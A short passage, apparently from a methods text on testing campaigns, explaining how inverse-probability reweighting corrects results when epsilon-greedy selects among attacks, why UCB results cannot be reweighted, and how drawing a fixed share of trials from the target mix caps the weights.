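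If the algorithm chooses at random and records its probabilities, the tester can also reweight the results to match a fixed mix. Li and colleagues do this for tasks, weighting each one by its probability in the target mix divided by its probability of selection. For a uniform mix of four attacks, a trial gets a weight of 0.25/0.925, or 0.27, if epsilon-greedy chose its attack with probability 0.925, and a weight of 10 if that probability was 0.025. As with audits, large weights make the estimate noisier. UCB doesn't choose at random, so reweighting can't correct its results. The tester can avoid both problems by drawing a fixed share of all trials from the target mix throughout the campaign. With a share of one in five, no weight can exceed 5.
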